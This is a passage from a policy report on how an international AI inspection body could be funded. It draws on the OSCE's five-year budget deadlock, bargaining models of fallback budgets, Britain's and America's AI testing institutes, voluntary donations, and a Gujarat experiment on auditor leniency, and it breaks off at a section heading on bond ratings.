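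Under Article 312, the EU's long-term financial framework sets yearly spending ceilings for at least five years. Every government has to agree to a new framework, so each has a veto. If the old one expires first, the ceilings for its last year continue until the governments and the Parliament agree on a successor. The current framework ends in 2027, so without a new one the 2027 ceilings would apply in 2028. But a ceiling doesn't authorise spending, and many EU programmes have their own laws that expire with the framework. The EU would need new laws to continue them.

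Together, these rules let a single government block a change to the ceilings but not the yearly budget, which needs only a qualified majority of governments and the Parliament's approval. An inspection body could divide the decisions in the same way. A veto over long-term ceilings might reassure its largest funders nearly as much as a veto over each budget, and they would have fewer chances to use it after a report they disliked.

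### The OSCE's five years without a budget

The OSCE has 57 participating states, including Russia, the United States and most of Europe. It observes elections, runs field missions in the Balkans, Moldova and Central Asia, and works to prevent conflicts. All 57 must agree to its budget.

The OSCE's fallback resembles the EU's. If a year begins without a budget, its *Financial Regulations* (1996) allow it to spend up to 25 per cent of the previous budget by 31 March, and then a twelfth of it each month. The regulations also call for extraordinary meetings to reach "an urgent decision", so they were presumably written for a short gap. But the OSCE did not adopt a budget for any year from 2022 to 2025. It ran on monthly allotments based on its 2021 budget of €138.2 million, or about €11.5 million a month.

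#### Who blocked agreement

Russia objected mainly to the work of the OSCE office that observes elections and monitors human rights (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*, 2026). Armenia and Azerbaijan also used their vetoes, because of disputes over the OSCE's work on Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory they had fought over. All three countries blocked a $143 million proposal in December 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *OSCE in Crisis Over Russian War on Ukraine*. A year later, the members agreed on each country's share for 2024, but Russia vetoed the budget, according to the Polish research institute PISM. Russia was also refusing to pay its contributions.

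The dispute over Nagorno-Karabakh ended when Armenia and Azerbaijan signed a peace deal in August 2025, and the OSCE closed the structures it had used for their negotiations. By then the United States had become an obstacle to agreeing a budget. In October the OSCE's Secretary General proposed a 2026 budget 16.6 per cent larger than the 2021 budget. The American representative called this "untenable" and asked the organisation to keep to its current budget (Brucker (2025), in *Response to the Secretary General's Presentation of the 2026 Unified Budget Proposal*). Two months later the United States wanted a cut of at least €15 million by December 2026 and threatened to leave, according to Liechtenstein (2025), in *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE's mounting challenges and struggle for relevance*.

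#### What the freeze cost

In October 2025, the OSCE's Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, told members that prices in Austria, where the organisation has its headquarters, had risen by 27.4 per cent over the years without a budget (*Unified budget proposal Presentation to the Permanent Council*). At that rate, the €138.2 million would have bought what €108 million bought in 2021, a loss of about 22 per cent. The loss is a rough estimate for the whole organisation, because more than half of its 2026 budget is for missions in other countries.

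The OSCE could continue established projects but not start new ones, according to the Arms Control Association. By late 2023 staff were leaving because their salaries had lost value, and the OSCE had frozen hiring and wasn't replacing them. "The organization is bleeding out," said its chairman, Bujar Osmani of North Macedonia, as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *OSCE in Russia's Tight Grip at Year-End Meeting*. By 2025, 20 to 30 per cent of posts were vacant in some parts of the organisation.

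In October 2025 the OSCE's central secretariat expected to be about €2.1 million short by the end of the year. Sinirlioğlu warned that it would be unable to pay for energy, utilities or basic computer services, and that the shortage would affect daily work from November. The fallback rule didn't let him spend more, so he had to ask all 57 states for permission. On 30 October they released €2,028,500 from the previous year's surplus (OSCE, *2025 Additional and Revised Provisional Expenditure Authorization for the Secretariat*, 2025). The largest item was €835,000 for conferences and interpretation. Without it, the members would have struggled to hold meetings about the budget. Canada supported the payment but called the piecemeal approach "bad financial management practice".

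The organisation had a surplus despite being so short of money, probably partly because the freeze applied to the details of the budget as well as the total. Managers needed the members' consent to move money between main programmes, and the official list of posts also dated from 2021. A vacant post could therefore leave money unspent in one department while another couldn't pay its bills. The heads of the field missions asked for more freedom over posts so that they could cut costs, and the British ambassador said that the old list had made it harder to respond to new needs (Holland (2025), in *Presentation of the 2026 Unified Budget Proposal*).

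The OSCE also had €23.9 million in unpaid contributions at the end of 2025, about 17 per cent of a year's budget.

#### The cuts that secured consensus

On 19 March 2026 the members adopted a budget of €123.1 million, €15.1 million (10.9 per cent) less than the 2021 budget. The United States got the cut it had asked for nine months before its deadline. Adjusted for the same Austrian inflation, the new budget was worth about 30 per cent less than the 2021 budget.

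The cuts removed the equivalent of 405 full-time posts, according to a statement by EU members in the OSCE's *1558th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2026). The OSCE (2026) expected fewer people to leave, "more than 100" of about 2,000, presumably because many posts were already vacant. The mission in Kosovo reduced its regional centres from five to three. The internal oversight office, which looks for fraud and waste, lost staff and 82 per cent of its operating budget, though auditors had already warned that its capacity was at a critical minimum.

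The EU members joined the consensus because they preferred this budget to having no budget and "maintaining the status quo". Britain gave a similar reason. Supporters of the OSCE had found the freeze so damaging that they accepted less money in exchange for being able to plan.

On 27 November 2026 the members also adopted a budget for 2027. It is €123.2 million, only 0.1 per cent more than the 2026 budget, according to TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026). Russia's representative said that his country agreed because the drafters took account of its comments, and that spending on the human rights institutions would stay at the 2026 level. The agreement also required a temporary pay freeze, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026).

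The American cut is therefore likely to last. If the members don't agree on a budget for 2028, the OSCE will fall back on €123.2 million instead of €138.2 million. The United States can now preserve most of the saving by refusing to agree to a larger budget.

Still, the OSCE survived. If its fallback had been zero, any one of its 57 states could have removed its authority to spend by blocking the budget in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An inspection body with the OSCE's rule could probably survive a deadlock too, but it would do less each year, and its supporters would eventually be tempted to accept permanent cuts to get an agreement.

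### Bargaining when no agreement is an option

The OSCE's supporters had to compare each proposal with what would happen if they rejected it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled this comparison in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, one side proposes a budget and the other can only accept or refuse it. If the other side refuses, spending is set at the fallback level.

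In a simple example, two members each have a veto. Member L wants a budget of 80 and member H wants 150. Each prefers budgets closer to its own figure. They can't trade favours on other issues, and there is time for only one proposal.

- **With a fallback of 100**, nothing can change. L refuses any increase, because it would take the budget further from 80. H refuses any cut, because it would take the budget further from 150.
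- **With a fallback of 60**, both want more. L would be 20 below its preferred budget if it refused everything, so it will accept anything up to 100, which is 20 above. If H makes the proposal, it can ask for 100 and get it. If L makes the proposal, it asks for 80, and H accepts because 80 is better than 60.
- **With a fallback of 0**, L would be 80 below its preferred budget, so it would accept anything up to 160. H can therefore propose 150, exactly what it wants. If L proposes, it still gets 80, because H prefers that to nothing.

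The fallback could also be too high for both H and L. If it had grown to 170, H would accept any budget between 130 and 170, so L could bring the budget down to 130. H would propose 150.

| Fallback | Budget if L proposes | Budget if H proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 150 |
| 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 170 | 130 | 150 |

A lower fallback can lead to a higher budget if H writes the proposal, because it makes refusal worse for L. Someone who wanted a large inspection body might therefore argue for a fallback of zero and for letting the secretariat draft the budget.

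That argument fails if another member with a veto, N, wants no inspection at all. With a fallback of zero, N refuses every proposal and the body closes, which is what N wants. With a fallback of 60, N still refuses any increase, but L and H refuse any cut, so the body continues with 60. The same happens at 100 or 140. As long as N has a veto and the fallback is no higher than 150, the budget equals the fallback. The fallback is therefore the most important number for the founding agreement to specify.

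The OSCE fits this model only partly. Its fallback of €138 million lay between the larger budget the Secretary General wanted and the smaller one the United States came to demand, so the model predicts a deadlock. But the model treats a budget as a single number, and Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan mainly objected to particular activities. The model also assumes that refusing a proposal leaves everyone with the fallback. The American threat to leave weakened that assumption, because refusing a cut might have meant an OSCE without the United States. L could make the same threat in the example. With a fallback of 100, L can't get a cut by voting, but H might accept 90 if it believed L would otherwise leave.

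### What happened in Oregon's schools

Romer and Rosenthal tested their ideas on school districts in Oregon in *Bureaucrats versus Voters* (1979) and *Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (1982). A district could raise a certain amount in property tax without asking anyone, but needed local voters' approval to raise more. If they refused, it had to manage with the basic amount, which in some districts was too little to keep the schools open.

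The fallback differed from place to place for historical reasons, so it was possible to look for an effect on spending. The results supported the model. Districts tended to spend more than a voter in the middle of the local range would have chosen, and the threat of closing the schools helped school boards get larger budgets approved.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Romer and Rosenthal had to estimate what the middle voter wanted because they could not observe it directly. A board that lost a vote could usually hold another, so voters could refuse once and hope for a lower request. More importantly for an inspection body, very few Oregon voters wanted the schools to close for good. The studies show how a low fallback affects people who want the service but would like to pay less, which might describe Japan or Germany. They provide little evidence about how a government behaves when it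 would welcome an end to inspections.

Some Oregon districts did close their schools for a time after losing votes, so the threat was not always empty. To prevent closures, the state's voters approved a measure in 1987 that let districts keep collecting their previous levy.

### When today's budget becomes tomorrow's fallback

The 1978 model takes the fallback as given. Under a rule like the OSCE's, each budget that members pass sets the next fallback, so they also have to think about future negotiations.

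Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan compared two rules for spending when no new budget is agreed in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (2014). In their model, two parties divide a fixed amount of money each year between a public good, which both value to some extent, and payments to themselves. One party proposes a division, which takes effect only if the other accepts it. If they disagree, the public good gets nothing that year under the first rule and the same amount as the year before under the second.

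Spending on the public good is higher if last year's level continues when no new budget is agreed than if spending falls to zero. When refusing a proposal would leave the public good with nothing, a party that can't make the proposal may have to accept a poor deal. Keeping last year's level protects that party, and it gives a party that expects to lose the power to propose a reason to set a decent level while it can. Before they know who will make the proposals, both parties can expect to do better under this rule if they care enough about the future, the power to propose changes hands often, and they value the public good to a similar degree.

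This result supports using last year's budget as the fallback, but only under those conditions. The United States and China might value inspection very differently, particularly if one were well ahead in AI. The result is also purely mathematical, and the model has no member that, like N, would rather have none of the public good.

By the same reasoning, if every increase becomes part of the next fallback, a cautious member may refuse even a temporary one, such as extra money to investigate a serious accident. Members could put one-off spending in a separate decision that doesn't count towards the fallback. The OSCE did something similar in March 2026, when it set aside up to €2.9 million from its surplus for the cost of dismissing staff, separately from the €123.1 million budget.

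In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (2017), Bowen, Chen, Eraslan and Zápal found that when the value of a public good changes over time, a fallback budget fixed at last year's amount typically leads to waste, because a party that prefers the old amount can block a sensible change. A fallback that adjusts to circumstances can avoid this. For AI inspectors, the obvious circumstances to track are the number of new models and the cost of testing them.

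### How quickly a frozen budget loses its value

If costs rise by 5 per cent a year, a frozen budget of 100 will buy only as much as 95.2 buys today after one year (100 ÷ 1.05), and as much as 78.4 buys today after five (100 ÷ 1.05⁵). The budget loses buying power much faster if costs rise by 30 per cent a year.

| Yearly rise in costs | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
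|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 91 | 86 | 78 |
| 10% | 91 | 83 | 75 | 62 |
| 30% | 77 | 59 | 46 | 27 |

The OSCE's experience was close to the first row. The last row is plausible for AI inspectors, at least for a year or two. In the illustrative $80 million budget, total costs would rise by 30 per cent in a year if the computing cost of each test rose to about 2.4 times its previous level and all other costs rose by 4 per cent.

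Inspections would probably shrink faster than the table suggests, because other costs are harder to cut. The illustrative budget has $51 million for technical staff, computing and visits, and $29 million for secure sites, administration and offices. Suppose all costs rise by 5 per cent a year and the body can't cut back on sites, administration or offices. After five years, those would cost $37 million, leaving $43 million for inspection work that would by then cost $65 million. The body could afford about 66 per cent of its original inspections, though its total budget would still buy 78 per cent of what it used to.

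A member that wanted weaker inspection could then refuse increases, say it was protecting taxpayers, and wait, without having to propose cuts or defend them.

Monthly limits would make the freeze worse. If the body could commit only a twelfth of $80 million at a time, or $6.7 million, it would struggle to sign a yearly contract for computing or hire people for more than a few weeks. The fallback should therefore cover the whole year from 1 January. It should also let the head of the body move money between departments and change the list of posts, so that a deadlock doesn't produce the same mixture of surpluses and unpaid bills as at the OSCE.

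### Automatic growth and the members' control

The simplest way to keep inflation from eroding the fallback budget is to let it rise without a vote. In October 2025 Sinirlioğlu supported a proposal from a group of OSCE members for automatic inflation adjustment. Britain later argued for an inflation-adjusted budget for 2027 because it thought another real-terms cut would probably fall on field missions and other front-line work (Ford, in *Presentation of the 2027 Unified Budget Proposal*). The members instead kept the budget almost unchanged and froze pay.

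Governments have some reasonable objections to automatic growth. A legislature that has to cut spending at home will resent an international bill that rises by itself. Staff have less reason to look for savings if the formula covers whatever they spend. Members who are happy with the formula's result may stop negotiating, since the budget will grow even if they concede nothing.

Even friendly governments can refuse to cover costs that an organisation can't control. In March 2026 the EU members acknowledged that the cost of the OSCE's language and computer services depended partly on market prices, but said they couldn't authorise any more money for them "this year or in the foreseeable future". Computing for AI tests would have the same problem, and its price could rise much faster.

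The formula would cause less resentment if it covered only work that members had already approved. It could multiply the number of new models that meet a fixed definition by the market price of running an agreed set of tests. An outside auditor would measure that price each year. The body couldn't raise its own budget by being wasteful, because its actual spending wouldn't enter the calculation. Adding a new kind of test would need the members' approval.

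The ceiling matters more in a long deadlock than in an ordinary budget. Members might accept a computing budget that doubles every year for two years, but after five years of doubling it would rise from $15 million to $480 million. Suppose the whole fallback budget could grow by at most 15 per cent a year. If costs rose by 30 per cent a year, the body would have $161 million after five years and could do 54 per cent of its original work, twice as much as with a frozen budget. The annual bill for a member with a 22 per cent share would rise from $17.6 million to $35.4 million.

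A time limit would give the members back some control. The fallback could follow the formula, under the 15 per cent ceiling, for the first two years of a deadlock. After that, it would rise only with general inflation unless two-thirds of the members voted to keep the formula. Members who liked the automatic growth would have a reason to negotiate before the two years ran out. A hostile member could still wait for the deadline, but it would need more than a third of the members on its side to slow the growth, and the inspectors would not have fallen far behind by then.

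A two-thirds majority should also be able to cut the fallback at any time, in case the formula produces a figure that nearly everyone considers absurd. Neither the United States nor China could then stop the fallback's growth alone. They could negotiate a lower ceiling before joining, when the inspectors would not yet have written a report that either country wanted to punish them for.

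## Could states pay through national institutes or voluntary gifts instead?

National institutes and gifts can pay for good technical work, and they can start years before a treaty takes effect. But they are a poor main source of money for an international inspectorate, because each government can stop the work it dislikes and states tend to give less than inspection is worth to them collectively. They would be more useful alongside binding shares of the budget. National institutes could run many of the tests, and gifts could cover the first year or two.

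Governments that don't want to owe an assessed contribution could each fund an institute at home and share the results, send their own inspectors to each other's developers, or give money voluntarily to a joint body.

### What Britain and the United States spend

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million per financial year, a little under $90 million. The government set aside £240 million for it in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, enough for about three and a half years at that rate. The government added £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026); Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)). Spread over three years, the new money would raise the yearly total to £106 million. AISI also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, so its cash budget understates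 its resources.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million. Up to $10 million of that comes from Congress, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. An Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives $10 million, probably because it leaves out the loan.

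The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. A limited version that ran basic tests and left little time for work with industry or foreign partners would cost $26 million. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, but officials prepared it before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

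The $84 million is close to both AISI's budget and the $80 million of this report's invented inspection body. That is some evidence that a serious testing organisation costs about this much, though the figures aren't independent, because the think tank compared its staffing estimates with AISI's. The budgets also cover different work, since CAISI would spend part of its money promoting American standards abroad and would have no data centres to visit. The think tank estimates computing costs by adding 8 per cent to the cost of staff and overheads, which gives CAISI only about $6 million for computing. That will soon be too little if the price of testing the newest models keeps rising as fast as it did until late 2025.

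### What money can't fix

CAISI's worst problems in 2026 had little to do with its budget. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. He was reportedly removed in part because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and by November officials had asked the staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

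Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

A larger budget would give CAISI more testers. AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But more money wouldn't have got the assessments published in June, because publishing a finished report online costs almost nothing and the government that pays for the work gave the order to stop.

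Money wouldn't have made anyone act on CAISI's findings either. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government blocked it, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people close to the president. Nobody in the government or at the developers is legally required to consider CAISI's findings.

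AISI has no legal power over developers either, so legal authority can't explain why it has done better. Developers give it access voluntarily, as a Bloomberg columnist noted in Mint while arguing that it should have more power. The government does listen to AISI, though. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the national cybersecurity agency. A future prime minister could end that arrangement as easily as the White House removed Burns.

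In June a House committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but according to Transformer it would mostly let the centre continue its present work. To change what happens after a bad test result, Congress would have to require developers to submit their models, require CAISI to publish its results, and say who must respond. An international body would need the same powers in its founding agreement, however it was funded.

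### A network of institutes

A government can set up a national institute quickly because it doesn't need a treaty. AISI grew from nothing to more than 100 technical staff in about three years, and many of them took a pay cut to join. The IAEA wasn't founded until nearly four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

A network also keeps working when one member drops out. AISI's programme didn't depend on CAISI's, so American political decisions couldn't close it. If they had shared a budget, losing the largest contributor would have hurt every member.

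The main weakness of relying on national institutes is that they may not get access to the models. AISI tests American models because American developers let it. The US government has already imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and could presumably use similar powers to keep an unreleased model away from foreign testers. The institutes compare their methods through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but China was not a founding member. A network like this could leave the inspection of most Chinese developers to the Chinese government, and it gives countries without an institute no right to see anything.

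Separate institutes may also repeat each other's work. In the illustrative budget, a full test costs about $1.3 million per model, so one institute could test 30 models for $39 million. If five institutes each tested all 30, they would spend $195 million. Some repetition is worth paying for because a government may trust only its own testers, but five full sets of tests would be wasteful.

The OPCW uses national laboratories without relying on any one of them. It chooses at least two laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests and sends them samples from its chemical weapons investigations. An AI inspection body could similarly send each model to two national institutes outside the developer's country and publish both results itself. It would then need fewer technical staff of its own. But it would still need a dependable budget to choose the models, secure access to them and publish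 the findings, because a government under criticism would most want to stop those steps.

### Each state pays its own inspectors

The United States and Russia used a different arrangement to check each other's nuclear forces. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, each could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and by early 2023 they had carried out 328 in total. Each government employed its own inspectors and decided how much to spend on doing the inspections well, so there was no joint budget that either could block.

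Paying through national institutes would suit the United States and China in some ways. Neither would have to trust an international official's judgement of the other's models, and neither could leave the inspections to someone else. They could also pay for the site inspectors in MIRI's November 2025 draft this way.

However, the New START inspections ended for reasons other than money. The two sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Paying inspectors separately protects them from a budget veto, but it doesn't help when the host won't let them in. An international body would have this problem too, though a state that shut out the body's inspectors would be breaking a promise to every member instead of to one rival.

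Other countries would also learn little from a bilateral arrangement. The American and Russian inspection reports stayed between the two governments, and Washington and Beijing might prefer to keep theirs private. If Japan, Germany and Kenya wanted to see for themselves, each would need its own team and right of entry, and developers would have to deal with several sets of inspectors. Developers would also have good reason to suspect espionage, because a foreign official who tests an unreleased model learns a lot about what it can do, whereas missile inspectors could count warheads under covers without learning much about their design.

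### Why gifts tend to fall short

Suppose every dollar spent on inspection is worth 60 cents to each of three states, because a safer industry protects them all. A state that gives a dollar on its own gets 60 cents of benefit, so it loses 40 cents. But the three states together gain $1.80, so if they split the cost, each would pay about 33 cents and get 60 cents of benefit.

Now suppose that each state decides separately whether to give $10 million:

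| States that give | Total spent | Net result for each giver | Net result for each non-giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30 million | $8 million gain | n/a |
| 2 | $20 million | $2 million gain | $12 million gain |
| 1 | $10 million | $4 million loss | $6 million gain |
| None | $0 | n/a | $0 |

If all three give, each gains $8 million, but any one of them can raise its gain to $12 million by stopping. Once one stops, the other two gain only $2 million each, and either can raise that to $6 million by stopping too. The last giver would then lose money, so it also stops.

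In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser worked out the theory for states of different sizes. A large member usually values the common defence most, so it pays for much of that defence whatever the others do. The small members already benefit from this spending and have little reason to add to it. Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO's larger economies did tend to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The alliance still spends too little, because each member ignores the benefit to the others when it decides how much to spend. One remedy is for members to share the cost of each additional unit of defence by agreed percentages, as states do under a scale of assessments.

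The theory also helps explain why national institutes get money more easily than shared ones. States spend more on a common good when they keep part of the benefit. Britain would owe about $3 million of an $80 million inspection budget on the UN scale, yet it spends nearly 30 times as much on AISI, whose expertise and early access to models stay in Britain. The United States would owe $17.6 million, more than it spends on CAISI. Binding shares would therefore raise the most extra money from countries that do little testing at home.

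Real governments have options that the three in the table lack. They can promise to give if others do, and they can embarrass those that don't. But persuasion doesn't always raise enough money. Most governments value the IAEA's inspectorate, yet some of its verification needs remain unfunded.

### What donors get in return

Voluntary gifts can raise a great deal of money, as they do for the WHO, which gets most of its funding from them. Donors earmark most of this money, and they give partly because an earmark lets a minister tell voters what their taxes bought.

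Voluntary funding also changes who runs the organisation. Erin Graham, a political scientist, argued in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules are a form of government. Members who pay compulsory shares into a common budget decide together how to spend it, whereas a donor who attaches conditions to a gift in effect makes a private contract with the secretariat, and the other members have little say. In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), she traced how the UN moved from compulsory shares towards conditional gifts through rule changes that seemed minor when governments made them. Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods similarly concluded in *Trojan Multilateralism* (2013), a study of health organisations, that projects that look multilateral can serve the priorities of a few donors.

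Donors could skew an inspection body's choice of what to inspect. The US government might offer $20 million for tests of Chinese models, and China might offer the same for visits to American data centres. Even if every test were honest, the body would examine most closely the developers whose home governments had the richest rivals. A developer whose home government had few rivals, or a risk that no donor found interesting, would get less attention than it deserved. Curl adds that staff have to spend time raising money and reporting back to donors.

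WHO's members have been trying to reverse this. In May 2022 they agreed to raise assessed contributions in stages until these equalled half of the organisation's 2022–2023 base budget, by 2030–2031 at the latest. They approved a 20 per cent increase in 2023 and a second in 2025. By then the United States had announced it was leaving, and WHO had to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. The increases gave WHO more money that donors couldn't redirect, but not nearly enough to replace funding from the United States, its largest government donor.

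Judging by WHO's timetable, an inspection body that starts on gifts would probably find it slow and difficult to add binding shares later. Although WHO's members all agreed that the old system was a problem, the change will take most of a decade, and each stage needs the approval of governments that are used to paying less.

### Limits on gifts

Rules about which gifts to accept can limit the damage. Curl recommends three that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed: a minimum number of donors for each project, a cap on any one donor's share of a programme's budget, and a list, drawn up in advance, of the restrictions donors may place on their gifts. The list might let a donor restrict its money to vaccines, but not to coronavirus vaccines made in its own country. An inspection body could accept money for tests of biological risk in general but refuse money for tests of a named company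 or country.

A cap on each donor's share only works if the body is willing to refuse money. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent, the United States offers $50 million, and other donors give $60 million between them. The body could accept only $15 million of the American offer, which is 20 per cent of the resulting $75 million. Refusing the other $35 million would be hard for a director with unpaid bills. But the body would then lose at most a fifth of its gifts if any one donor withdrew.

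The cap should apply to each programme as well as to the total. Otherwise, a donor that gave only 5 per cent of all gifts could still be the sole funder of the one team it cared about. The body should also treat a government and any foundations or companies it controls as a single donor, or the government could easily evade the cap by giving through them.

These rules make gifts safer but not reliable. Several donors can lose interest at once, particularly in a recession, and all of them could object to the same report. Under Curl's principle that a body should be able to do its core work without any donations, gifts would pay only for extras, such as one-off studies.

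### Start-up money from foundations

Foundations could at least pay to start an organisation. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) proposed that they do this without waiting for governments to finish negotiating. The institution would bring governments together, gather experts, develop good practice and publish what it learned, but it would not carry out inspections. A foundation can pay people who know how to test a model, but it can't give them the right to enter a data centre.

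Found
ation gifts are also small compared with the cost of inspection. Harris and Deb estimated that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That is roughly $17 million a year for all AI governance and policy work, about a fifth of the hypothetical body's budget. Foundations may be giving more now, but they would still have to give up much of their other work to fund a full inspectorate for long.

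Research into inspection methods is a better fit, because it has a definite cost and anyone can use the results. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, calls for funds to help develop ways for states to check developers' safety claims, and eventually those of other states. It also calls for a wide range of governments and philanthropists to contribute, so that the research stays independent. A similar effort, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, already supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. The institute reported in February 2026 that the coalition behind the project had £27 million and was funding 60 projects.

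Private money can also cover a gap while state funding changes. When the UN lowered the maximum share of its budget that any one member had to pay in 2000, other members had to make up the difference at short notice. The American businessman Ted Turner offered about $34 million to cover it for a year, and the change went ahead. A similar gift could let an inspection body hire its first staff and equip a secure site while legislatures were approving their first payments.

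The founding agreement should set an end date for the foundations' funding, perhaps two years after the first assessed contributions fall due. Otherwise, governments would be tempted to let the foundations keep paying. The agreement should also give the body a fallback budget for its first year that doesn't depend on the gifts. The body would have to ask where each foundation's money came from, since some large donors to AI safety work have also invested in AI developers. A gift from such a donor raises much the same problem as one from the developer itself.

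## Do inspectors go easier on those who pay them?

Inspectors often go easier on paying clients, at least when those clients can also choose their inspector. It's less clear that payment alone has this effect. An AI inspection body would employ its own staff and decide which models to examine, so developers' money would be less dangerous than in an ordinary audit market. The body would still be at risk if a few companies or states supplied most of its income.

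### Three reasons to be lenient

A factory that hires an auditor both chooses and pays the auditor. Either could lead to a more lenient report.

If clients can choose their auditor, a strict auditor loses business to a lenient one, even if somebody else pays. If clients pay but can't choose, the auditor may still feel obliged to them or worry that they will dispute the invoice. The pressure also depends on how much of the auditor's income a client supplies. Losing a client that supplies 1 per cent does little harm, but losing one that supplies 40 per cent would mean dismissing staff.

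To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to change one and leave the others alone:

| Possible cause | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| The client chooses the inspector | Assign inspectors at random, but make clients pay the same fees as before |
| The client pays | Let clients keep choosing, but have someone else pay the same fees |
| The client supplies much of the income | Keep the rules the same, and compare inspectors that have many clients with inspectors that have few |

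The researcher would also need to know how many faults each company actually has. If an auditor finds fewer faults at the companies that pay it, those companies may be better run.

Nobody seems to have run all three tests. Most existing studies change two or more things at once, though some contain clues about which change mattered.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required its dirtier industrial plants to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. Even so, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than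 it cost to take the measurements (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

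1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

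Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. In 29 per cent of readings there, the auditor had reported a legal level of pollution when the true level was above the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Most of the auditors' dust readings (73 per cent) were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Many auditors seem to have made up numbers that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

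Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a legal level of pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at those that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Part of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants under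 the old system. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

These results are impressive, but they don't show the effect of payment alone, because the new system changed the choice of auditor, the payer, the size of the fee and the checking at once. Duflo and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these changes. They add that a fixed fee from a central pool would probably have done little without random assignment, since plants would still have looked for a lenient auditor.

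Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. There was also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after the engineers checked their work there, even though those plants still chose and paid them.

Dependence on one big client probably doesn't explain the false reports. In the first year, 42 audit firms filed 340 reports on plants in the study, about eight per firm, and they may also have had clients outside the study. Losing a typical plant's business couldn't have ruined an auditor, but a firm with a reputation for strictness could have lost many plants.

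The researchers raised the money for the central pool, and the plants paid nothing into it. The experiment therefore didn't test a pool funded by the inspected companies, which is what a levy on AI developers would create.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

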